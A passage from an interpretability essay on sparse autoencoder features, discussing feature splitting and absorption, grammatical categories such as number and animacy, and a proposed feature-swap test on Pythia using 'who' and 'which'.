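Trees suit nested categories, such as nouns and plural nouns, but number and animacy cross, since both singular and plural nouns can be animate or inanimate. In a Tree SAE, each feature has one parent, so "plural animate" must go under either "plural" or "animate". In Muchane and colleagues' design, each general feature can use only one entry from its small dictionary at a time, so a noun feature could not use separate entries for number and animacy on the same word. None of these studies tested agreement,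 and the low absorption rates for spelling may not carry over to number.

### When fine distinctions are grammatical

Some of the narrow features may represent distinctions the model needs, because grammar often depends on classes of words. English uses *who* for people and *which* for things, and *many* with nouns that can be counted but *much* with those that can't. In British English, *committee* can take a singular or plural verb. In standard Arabic, plural nouns for people usually take plural agreement, while other plural nouns take the feminine singular. Distinguishing plural people from plural objects would therefore help a model trained on Arabic predict agreement.

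Chanin and colleagues also accept that splitting is not always bad. One of their dictionaries had separate features for words starting with capital *L* and lowercase *l*, which may be more useful than a single feature for some purposes. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Researchers could use relative pronouns to test whether Pythia uses its distinction between plural people and plural objects, which makes no difference to the verb. They could replace the feature for plural people with the one for plural objects after *the farmers*, then compare the probabilities of *who* and *which*. If *which* became more likely while the model still predicted a plural verb, the model would be using the difference in meaning. But it could still represent that meaning separately from number, so the result would not rule out that the dictionary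 had merged the two into one feature.

Absorption is harder to defend this way because, although some grammars use the class "plural nouns for people", none uses "all plural nouns except *women*".
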